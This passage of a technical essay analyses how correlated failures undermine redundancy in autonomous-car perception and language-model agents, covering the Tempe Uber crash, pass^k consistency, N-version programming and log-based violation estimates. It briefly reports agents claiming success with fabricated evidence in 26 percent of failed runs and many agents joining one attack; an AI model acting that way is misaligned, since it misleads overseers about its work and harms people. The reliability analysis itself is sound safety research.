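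But some misses last only a moment. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) tested YOLO, a widely used detector, on images that fixed cameras took one second apart. YOLO often found an object in one image and missed it in the next, even when the number of objects had not changed. Slight changes in light or blur can push an object below the detector's confidence threshold. These brief misses raise the miss rate but add little danger if a tracker keeps following the object until the detector finds it again, so two detectors with the same miss rate can differ greatly in safety depending on how long their misses last.

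Motro and Ghosh describe a longer gap, in which a detector lost a distant car in the KITTI data for three frames. They compared two trackers that, before the gap, both gave a 99.9 percent probability that the car existed. One tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5 percent. Its estimate falls to 11 percent after three misses, because three in a row would be very unlikely if the car were still there. The other tracker allows for persistent misses, and its estimate falls only to 87.5 percent.

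Motro and Ghosh's persistent model is a two-state chain like the one for tool-using agents. With their parameters, the detector misses about 2.5 percent of the time after a detection and 52.5 percent after a miss, so the average is still 5 percent. If an object were constantly in view, the detector would miss it for 14 frames in a row about once every five hours, compared with about once every five billion years if misses were independent. The parameters are illustrative, so neither figure is a prediction for a real car.

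Allowing for persistent misses hardly improved their actual tracker. Its score on a standard measure of tracking accuracy rose from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. They suggest that the tracker already accounted for blocked views, which left few unexpected misses. The measure is also a poor test of safety because it adds up errors over all frames, so a rare long gap barely affects it.

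A better test would count the runs of misses in recorded drives and compare the total with the number the per-frame rate implies. A narrow search found no study that reports both numbers.

### What long gaps do in simulation

Simulations can at least show how much it would matter if perception failures persisted across frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaces a car's sensors and detector with a *perception error model*, which takes the true positions of objects in a simulator, adds errors, and passes the result to the driving software, in this case Baidu's Apollo. Because the model's errors can depend on one another over time, it can produce a few long gaps in detection or many short ones at the same average miss rate.

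In one set of tests by Piazzoni and colleagues, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while a two-state chain determined when the car's perception system missed that vehicle. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle was visible and the average length of the gaps. The share of runs without a collision rose with visibility up to about 75 percent and then levelled off. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and even with low visibility the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short enough. The researchers wrote this error model by hand, so the result does not show how long real gaps are. In *PEM*, Piazzoni (2023) describes how to build such models from public driving data.

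*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compared random detection misses with realistic lidar gaps, though it studied traffic lights rather than crashes. The simulated lights adjusted to the vehicles that self-driving cars detected. One version of the simulation dropped vehicles at random, and the other reproduced effects such as a truck blocking the view for some time. Both detected a similar number of vehicles on average, but the persistent gaps disrupted the lights more. Random misses usually left some vehicles visible in the same area or a moment later, so the control software could estimate the rest.

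*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection, just over half of them with perception errors. Missed detections significantly raised the odds of a collision. The simulator could hide a crossing car in two ways, either by making a new random draw in every 14.5-millisecond cycle or by making one draw for the whole run. At a setting of 50 percent, both methods hide the car half the time on average. But the cycle-by-cycle method needs 33 misses in a row to hide it for 0.48 seconds, and the chance that such a streak starts at any given cycle is one in 8.6 billion. Tests that inject only independent misses will therefore almost never produce a gap of that length.

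A perception gap can also lead to a crash after it ends. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and the car behind crashed in 27.3 percent of highway runs. These crashes happened after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, when the controller treated it as a new object and started braking an average of 0.6 seconds late.

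### The Tempe crash

The same loss of history played a part in a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did before the impact.

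| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
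| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. Without them, it usually treated her as static. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a new history, it assumed she would travel along the traffic lane she was in. It might have predicted that she would cross the road if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her that way consistently.

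At 1.5 seconds before impact, the Uber car's software planned a path around the woman ahead, but by 1.2 seconds the car could no longer steer around her. The software then held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact.

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to this gradually. At nearly 45 miles an hour, a stop within these limits takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so it could be wrong about her path for about 3.5 seconds and still stop in time, but it placed her entirely outside the car's path for 4.1 seconds.

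A count of missed detections would not have revealed this run of errors, because the system tracked her from the first detection until the crash. The error that mattered was in its prediction of her path, so no limit on the detector's miss rate, however strict, would have prevented the crash.

Piazzoni and colleagues recreated this failure in simulation. The detector picked up a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but in each frame the tracker had a set probability of losing her history. As that probability approached one half, the driving software, Apollo, could no longer estimate her speed, and it did not brake. In the car-following tests, by contrast, Apollo performed better with frequent short gaps than with rare long ones. The results differ because a vehicle ahead in the same lane is an obstacle wherever it was a moment ago, whereas Apollo needs a pedestrian's recent movements to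 predict that she will step into the car's path.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

### Whether several sensors fail together

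Self-driving cars often carry cameras, lidar and radar, so the other sensors may still detect an object that one sensor misses for many frames. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues that engineers should consider how many sensors a car has and how independently they fail, rather than judge each sensor in isolation. Weast was an executive at Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the question, but the calculation supports his argument if the sensors do fail independently. In the stopped-car example, one sensor produces a hazardous approach about once in 10,000 approaches. Two independent sensors would both do so on the same approach about once in 100 million approaches, or once every 50 million km.

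There are physical reasons to expect some independence between lidar and radar failures. Piazzoni and colleagues note that dark surfaces can degrade lidar, while metal objects can degrade radar. An object that is hard for one sensor to detect may therefore be easier for the other. But these differences don't establish how often both sensors miss the same object, and the calculation is very sensitive to that rate. If both miss the object for long enough in one approach in a million, the distance between hazardous approaches falls from 50 million km to less than 500,000 km.

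Even a weak correlation matters. If two sensors each miss a share p of frames and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same frame with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

At p = 0.01, independence gives 1 in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 makes it 11 in 10,000.

Bad weather can easily produce such a correlation. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) simulates driving in snow with error rates of 40 to 60 percent for 2-D detection and 25 to 60 percent for 3-D detection, chosen to resemble those in real bad weather. Suppose it snows 1 percent of the time, and two sensors each miss 60 percent of frames in snow and 1 percent otherwise. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same frame 0.37 percent of the time. Multiplying their average miss rates gives 0.025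 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 15. Nearly all the joint misses happen in snow, where they are also more likely to continue from one frame to the next.

Distance and blocked views are other common causes. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that all sensors perform worse at long range. A truck that hides a car from the camera will often also hide it from a lidar on the same roof.

Adding more networks that read the same sensor is a weaker remedy. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of simple networks processing the same sensor's data are not, in general, weakly correlated. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a "consensus on non-detection" of a stop sign partly blocked by a person in a real test at 25 miles an hour.

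How the car combines its sensors also matters. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) distinguishes redundancy from fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one estimate. Fusion can improve accuracy, but the estimate may depend on every sensor working. The paper's racing car instead used lidar and camera independently to locate the track markers.

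The car in Tempe had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures. The software combined the sensor data to classify objects, and one program then predicted every object's path. More sensors feeding the same program would not have fixed the lost history or the wrong path predictions. The car, a Volvo, also had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a separate safeguard. Uber had deactivated both without fully replacing them, and the NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of redundancy.

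## Repeated runs and many copies of one model

Two runs of a language model share the same weights and usually the same instructions, whereas a car's camera and lidar work on different physical principles. Operators still rely on extra attempts, copies and models to make up for failures, but this works less well the more often these backups all fail on the same tasks.

### Eight attempts at the same task

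*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer-service work. A language model played the customer, and the agent could look up orders and change a shop's database. A run succeeded if the database ended in the one correct state and the agent had told the customer everything necessary. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61.2 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt. Its chance of solving a task in all eight attempts was just under 25 percent.

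This second measure is *pass^k*, the chance that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 54 percent.

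The fall from 61 to 25 percent shows some inconsistency, as Yao and colleagues say, because a perfectly consistent agent would have stayed at 61 percent. But if every run had succeeded independently with the same 61.2 percent chance, pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or about 2 percent. GPT-4o was therefore far more consistent than independent runs with the same average success rate would have been.

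The gap arises because tasks differ in difficulty, so failures are concentrated on some of them. For example, an agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved the others 48 percent of the time would match both figures. Nearly all of its pass^8 would come from the tasks it always solved. Many other mixtures of success rates fit equally well, but a single rate for all tasks does not. While building the benchmark, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task at least 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and found that success rates varied widely between tasks.

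The 2 percent figure still applies to eight customers with unrelated requests, because each request is a new draw from the mix of tasks. The 25 percent figure applies when all eight want the same thing. Those customers are more likely to all be served without a failure, but if the agent handles their request badly, several of them will have a problem.

### Consistency in newer agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on every task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. An agent can fail a task with a wrong answer key on every run, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

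Their score for outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent's score is the average over tasks. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

These figures replace a lower range of 30 to 75 percent from an earlier version of the research. The original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so the old figures were the share of tasks with a unanimous outcome, a much harsher measure.

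The corrected score can be used to estimate how often a failure repeats. If a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that one run fails and the next succeeds is p(1 − p). With five runs per task, this chance averages (1 − consistency)/3.2 across tasks, after a correction for the small number of runs. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80 percent of the time and has a consistency of 0.85, so the chance of a failure followed by a success is 0.15/3.2, or 4.7 percent. The first run fails 20 percent of the time, so both runs fail 15.3 percent of the time, which means that 77 percent of failures repeat.

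| Agent on the tracker | Accuracy, percent | Outcome consistency | Failures that repeat, percent | If runs were independent, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0 | 0.85 | 77 | 20 |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6 | 0.83 | 79 | 25 |
| Least consistent | 50.3 | 0.55 | 72 | 50 |
| Least accurate | 16.7 | 0.80 | 92 | 83 |

The table suggests that retrying every failed task once would fix 23 percent of the most accurate agent's failures, whereas an operator might expect it to fix 80 percent. These are rough estimates, and agents in real use may be less consistent, because the researchers set the temperature (which controls randomness in a model's output) to zero wherever they could. A high consistency score is also not necessarily good, because an agent can get one by failing the same tasks every time, as the last row shows.

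Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks to one that fails unpredictably at the same rate, because developers can find the tasks it fails and add safeguards for them. That is reasonable if someone can recognize those tasks in advance, but the agents' own reports are of little use for this. On τ-bench, the confidence that most models reported after a task did not help predict whether they had solved it.

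Accuracy has risen faster than reliability in these tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they were no more reliable overall. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five "nines" of reliability (a 99.9 to 99.999 percent success rate), and that the pattern of the remaining failures would stop mattering only at that level. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it, though they admit they could be wrong. They expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

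An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day fails about once a day at three nines (99.9% reliability) and about once every 100 days at five nines (99.999%). The tracker's best agent fails one task in five, but benchmark tasks may be harder than an agent's daily work, so the agent may be closer to three nines than it looks.

An agent with a 99.9 percent success rate can still fail systematically. The one request in a thousand that it fails may be of a kind it always gets wrong, in which case no customer with that kind of request gets help.

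### Error rates that differ between settings

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general effect of uneven difficulty. They were studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the outputs are put to a majority vote. For each input, let θ be the share of all the programs that such teams might write that fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over inputs, the chance that both fail is

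(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Assuming independence gives only the first term, so the result is correct only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed together under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26 percent of tosses rather than the 25 percent expected under independence.

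The same formula applies to an agent if θ is its error rate in a particular *setting*, such as one type of task or one customer's database, and errors within each setting are independent. It also gives pass^2 exactly if success rates replace error rates.

The earlier example of easy and hard tasks has an error rate of 0.001 in half the settings and 0.019 in the other half. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.009², or 0.000081. Two given actions in the same setting are therefore both wrong with probability

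0.0001 + 0.000081 = 0.000181,

which is 1.81 times the figure for a uniform error rate of 0.01. The factor grows if the failure rule tolerates more errors. Three given actions are all wrong 3.4 times as often as under a uniform rate, and four given actions 6.5 times as often, because the hard settings contribute almost everything.

Variance in the error rate across settings can be harmful even when the average rate is low. If an agent always erred in 1 percent of settings and never in the rest, its average error rate would be 0.01, but two actions in the same setting would both be wrong 100 times as often as if errors were independent.

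In the example with rates of 0.001 and 0.019, the uneven agent's violation rate early in a run is about 1.8 times that of an agent with a uniform rate. However, its mean wait for two errors in a row is about 502,000 actions, compared with 10,100 for the uniform agent, so an engineer who compared only these means would conclude that the uneven agent was 50 times as safe.

The chance of a violation within a given number of actions is more informative:

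| Length of run, in actions | Chance of two errors in a row, uniform rate | Chance with half the settings easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 1,000 | 9.4 percent | 15 percent |
| 10,000 | 63 percent | 49 percent |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9 percent | 55 percent |

The uneven agent is worse in runs shorter than about 5,900 actions and better in longer ones. At 200 actions an hour, 5,900 actions is about 29 hours of continuous work. Half of the uneven agent's runs have a violation within about 12,400 actions, even though the mean number of actions before the first violation is 502,000.

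Anyone who publishes an agent's mean time to violation should therefore also state the chance of a violation within a period that matters to the user, such as a working day or the length of a typical job. The calculation is no harder, but it requires an estimate of how error rates vary between settings, not just their average.

That estimate also depends on which settings the agent will meet, so a violation rate is meaningful only for a stated mix of work. If hard settings made up 60 percent of the work in the example instead of half, the chance that two given actions are both wrong would rise by another 20 percent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that classical reliability figures don't transfer directly to AI agents, partly because an agent may meet websites, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list.

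### Programs that different people wrote

One way to reduce shared failures is to use agents that have less in common. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how well this works for conventional software. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

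Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded on more than 99 percent. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If their errors had been independent, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, according to their conclusion as quoted by Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems.

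The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest why. They gave surprisingly similar accounts of which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's point about uneven difficulty, that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake when the same part of a problem is hard for all of them.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment used only one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. But one counterexample is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independent errors.

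Testing can rarely show whether very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input about once in 100 million. A million tests would probably show no joint failure, even if joint failures were ten times as common as that. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software.

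Redundancy can still help, but it takes more programs than it would if errors were independent. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the majority vote must fail less than once in a billion inputs. Five programs are enough if their errors are independent, but it takes 17 if the errors are concentrated on difficult inputs. If more than half of all programs would fail on an input, adding programs makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

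Using deliberately different methods is more promising than using separate teams alone. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed with different methodologies and finds that the different methodologies make simultaneous failure less likely. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another.

The question has become practical again because language models have made code easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program. Versions from one language model in effect have the same author, so independent errors are less plausible than they were for versions written by 27 students.

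### A second model as a check

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
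|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Choosing at random is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a system that compares two answers will accept a shared wrong answer whether the models agree because they had similar training or because the question is misleading.

Choosing a checker from a different company only partly reduces shared errors. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for the other features in the analysis. A shared architecture added about 8 points. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from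 the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two models.

Suppose a second model checks the agent by answering the same question, and the system stops whenever their answers differ. A wrong action gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer. The table gives the mean wait until the first error gets through, assuming that each model is wrong 1 percent of the time and that someone repairs every error the check finds.

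| How the two models err | Mean wait, in actions |
|---|---|
| No second model | 100 |
| Independently, with wrong answers picked at random from three | 30,000 |
| Independently, with the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time | 16,700 |
| Independently within the easy and hard settings above, with the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time | 9,200 |
| Second model wrong in half the cases where the agent is, with the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time | 330 |

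The check multiplies the mean wait by 300 in the most favourable case and by a little over three in the least favourable. Most of that difference comes from how often both models are wrong. The 60 percent figure from Kim and colleagues covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure this. The last row's assumption that the checker fails on half of the agent's errors is illustrative. The tracker's repeat-failure rates of over 70 percent suggest that half may be too low when the checker is another run of the same agent.

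A shared mistake also distorts any error rate that the second model measures. Kim and colleagues had strong models judge weaker ones by comparing answers, and the judges overstated the weaker models' accuracy because they accepted the errors they shared. The bias was especially large for models from the judge's own company. When a judge assessed a model more accurate than itself, it marked correct answers as wrong. A weak checker will therefore miss some errors and also reject correct work. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against known correct answers.

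Asking more models has the same limitation. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on a difficult benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, all 37 would have missed the same question only about once in 137 billion questions if their errors were independent. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, but a vote among the models could not have produced the right answers to the rest.

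*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote of 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on 98 percent of questions.

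A software check can catch errors that copies of one model share, because it does not depend on a model's reading of the conversation. In τ-bench, for example, the database software rejects any payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But it enforces only the rules that someone has written into it. The airline's baggage rules exist only as text for the agent to follow, so the software accepts a wrong number of paid bags. A second language model can read those rules, but it may misread them in the same way as the agent.

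### Fleets of copies

Dependence between agents doesn't change a fleet's expected number of violations. The earlier fleet rates for the limit on unsafe actions therefore rely on having the right violation rate for one agent, but they don't assume that agents are independent. Dependence does change how many violations happen at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation each hour, so the fleet averages one violation an hour. The operator's staff can repair at most nine an hour. If the agents fail independently, ten or more violations in an hour should happen about once in a thousand years.

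Violations can also have a common cause, such as a faulty update or a misleading web page that many agents read. If this cause raises each agent's chance of a violation to 10 percent in one hour out of every thousand, and the chance is 0.09 percent in all other hours, the average stays at 1 in 1,000. The fleet still averages one violation an hour, but about every six weeks it has roughly 100 in a single hour.

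The limit on what the staff can handle is a window constraint across agents instead of across time. Like the limit on errors close together in one run, it can be exceeded often if failures are dependent, even when assuming independence makes it look very safe. If the operator doubled both the fleet and the staff, independent failures would be even less likely to overwhelm the staff, but the common cause would still do so every six weeks, with twice as many violations to repair each time.

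An operator is unlikely to notice the problem by comparing a few agents. In this example, the correlation between any two agents is only about 0.01, so a given pair would have violations in the same hour about once every ten years, compared with once every 114 years if their violations were independent. The pattern becomes visible only in fleet-wide counts, and only after at least one bad hour.

Agents can also influence each other directly. Rabanser and colleagues warn that when agents use each other's outputs, the others can accept one agent's false claim as a premise. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the same attack.

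Updating the fleet in stages limits the damage from a faulty new version, because the operator can stop after the first group fails. It does not help with a weakness that every version shares. Running several different models should help with some of those weaknesses, but the similarity of their errors limits the benefit.

Different models can still make similar choices, as a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20 percent received none. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since every model should rank a poorly qualified applicant low. But when one firm's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other 19 firms' decisions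 may not be independent of that mistake.

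## Estimating the violation rate from an agent's logs

Suppose an operator has logs from a coding agent and wants to claim that it makes three errors in a row less than once in a million actions. If errors are independent, an agent with a 1 percent error rate takes an average of 1,010,100 actions to make three in a row, which just meets the target. To defend the claim, the operator has to find the errors in the log, work out how they depend on each other, and show that the log is long enough to support the claimed rate.

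### Labelling and dating the errors

A log records commands and outputs, but not which actions were wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by agents built on seven models from 2025. A language model drafted the labels, and two people independently checked every failed run. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between 0.78 and 0.94, which is high for this kind of judgement.

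Researchers looked for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, in each of 1,184 failed runs. Its median position was step 7. Among the runs with a visible sign of trouble, the first sign appeared at a median of about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

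An operator who dates errors by their first visible sign will therefore put many of them in the wrong window. The harm comes mostly from delays that vary, since a constant delay would preserve the spacing between errors. Suppose an agent makes three errors in a row, and each comes to light after its own random delay of 0 to 20 steps. The dates the operator records would be consecutive only about 1 percent of the time, so the operator would miss nearly every violation. The operator can also count violations that didn't happen, because a test at the end of a run can expose three unrelated errors at once and make them look like a burst.

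Labelling during the run doesn't solve this yet. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the beginning of each run and judge whether the run could no longer be recovered. Even when given the task's requirements, the model caught only 28.8 percent of the unrecoverable runs. The agent's own account is also unreliable. In 26 percent of failed runs, it claimed success with fabricated evidence. For now, someone has to read the whole run afterwards to determine when the errors occurred.

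Successful runs need labels too, since 71 percent of them contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Counting one error for each of these runs and one for each failed run gives about 1,600 errors in some 63,000 steps, or 2.6 percent. The true rate must be higher, because many runs surely contained more than one error. Counting only the decisive errors in failed runs gives 1.9 percent.

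If the log is too long for people to read, an automatic labeller can do most of the work, but its mistakes need correcting. Let r be the share of errors it catches and f the share of correct actions it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

rp + f(1 − p).

If an agent errs on 1 percent of its actions (p = 0.01), and a monitor flags 80 percent of errors (r = 0.8) and 1 percent of correct actions (f = 0.01), the monitor flags 1.8 percent of all actions, and more than half of its flags are false. Using 1.8 percent as p in the formula for three independent errors in a row would overstate the violation rate almost sixfold. The operator can estimate r and f by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged actions, and then solve for p.

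### Fitting a Markov chain to the log

If errors in the logs are labelled, the operator can estimate p and, from the action after each error, the conditional error rate v. These two rates define the two-state chain used earlier for tool-using agents. But an agent may err more often in some activities than in others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a more detailed chain from logs.

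The program first describes each step by a few features, such as the tool used, any error code and whether the step was a retry. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps into m states, for example planning, calling a tool and retrying. The program tries several values of m and keeps the one that separates the groups best. Success and failure are two additional absorbing states.

Next it counts how often each state follows each other state. If state i occurs c_i times and state j follows it c_ij times, the estimated transition probability is

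(c_ij + 1)/(c_i + m + 2).

The added 1 prevents the program from treating a transition as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. It strongly affects the estimates for rare failures. With five states, a state that occurs 993 times and never leads to failure gets a failure probability of 1/1,000, which comes entirely from the added 1.

The program then tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. It fits a second chain, in which the next state also depends on the state before the current one, and compares the two chains using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favors a better fit but penalizes extra parameters. With five states, the second chain has 150 free parameters instead of 30, so AIC selects it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. In a short log, AIC may select the first chain even if the earlier state matters, because there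 is too little data to produce an increase that large.

The last check uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the chain's distribution of times to success with the times in the log. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. This check is not enough on its own. In the paper's experiment with 15 sets of runs generated from a process with two steps of memory, it accepted the one-step chain every time, while the AIC test rejected it every time. TraceToChain requires a chain to pass both. Neither test measures how errors are spaced, so an operator interested in violations should also compare the gaps between errors in the log with those the chain predicts.

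Once a chain has passed, matrix algebra gives the time to absorption. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states. Each entry of

(I − Q)^(−1)

is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another, and adding up a row gives the mean time to absorption. For the earlier model of clean and contaminated runs with recovery, the row for a clean start contains 200 and 20. The agent spends an average of 200 steps clean and 20 contaminated before it fails, which adds up to the 220 steps found before.

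For the paper's held-out test, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, using artificial Markov chains with some noise added rather than raw benchmark trajectories. They fitted a chain to half of each design's runs and compared its predictions with the other half. All seven chains passed, and the predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but the paper acknowledges that it has not shown that real agents behave like one. An error of 5 percentage points would also be far too large for an operator who wants to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100.

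The paper suggests checking for hidden differences between tasks by comparing the share of tasks that succeed in all k trials with the average success rate raised to the power k. For GPT-4o on τ-bench with k = 8, these figures are about 25 percent and 2 percent, a gap that would strongly suggest such differences.

### Adding a window counter

TraceToChain's chain ends when a task succeeds or fails, but the operator wants to know when three errors occur in a row. Modeling this requires an error rate for each state and a counter of consecutive errors, as in the Markov monitors for control loops. The counter can be 0, 1 or 2, and a third error in a row leads to a new absorbing state, the violation. With five activities, the chain would need 15 states. A rule against two errors in 50 actions would need 250, because the counter has to record how long ago the last error was.

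A made-up example shows why the activities matter. An agent errs on 0.1 percent of routine actions and 10 percent of retries. After a routine action, it starts retrying with probability 0.01, and after a retry it returns to routine work with probability 0.2. Its average error rate is 0.57 percent. If errors were independent at that rate, the first run of three errors would take 5.4 million actions on average. The six-state chain with a counter gives an average of 35,500 actions, because the agent makes most of its errors during short spells of retrying.

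This calculation assumes the agent works without stopping. If its work consists of separate runs and the counter restarts with each one, success and failure must also stay in the chain. The violation rate per action is then the chance of a violation in a run divided by the mean number of actions in a run.

### How much a log can prove

Suppose people check 3,000 actions and find no errors. The error rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The largest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce it 5 percent of the time:

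(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln(0.05), or 3.00. After n independent actions without an error, p is therefore below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 3,000 actions, the upper limit is 0.001.

The rule of three assumes that the checkers would notice a single error. When OpenAI's auditors looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies, they assumed they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 0.00286 percent, almost seven times the 0.00043 percent that the rule of three gives.

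Uncertainty about p grows when the operator converts p into a violation rate. If errors are independent and violations are rare, the violation rate is roughly proportional to p^a, where a is the number of errors in a violation. With three errors, if the estimate of p is off by a factor of 3, the violation rate is off by a factor of 27. Suppose people check 300 actions and find three errors. The estimate of p is 1 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Across that interval, the mean wait for three errors in a row ranges from about 42,000 actions to more than 100 million.

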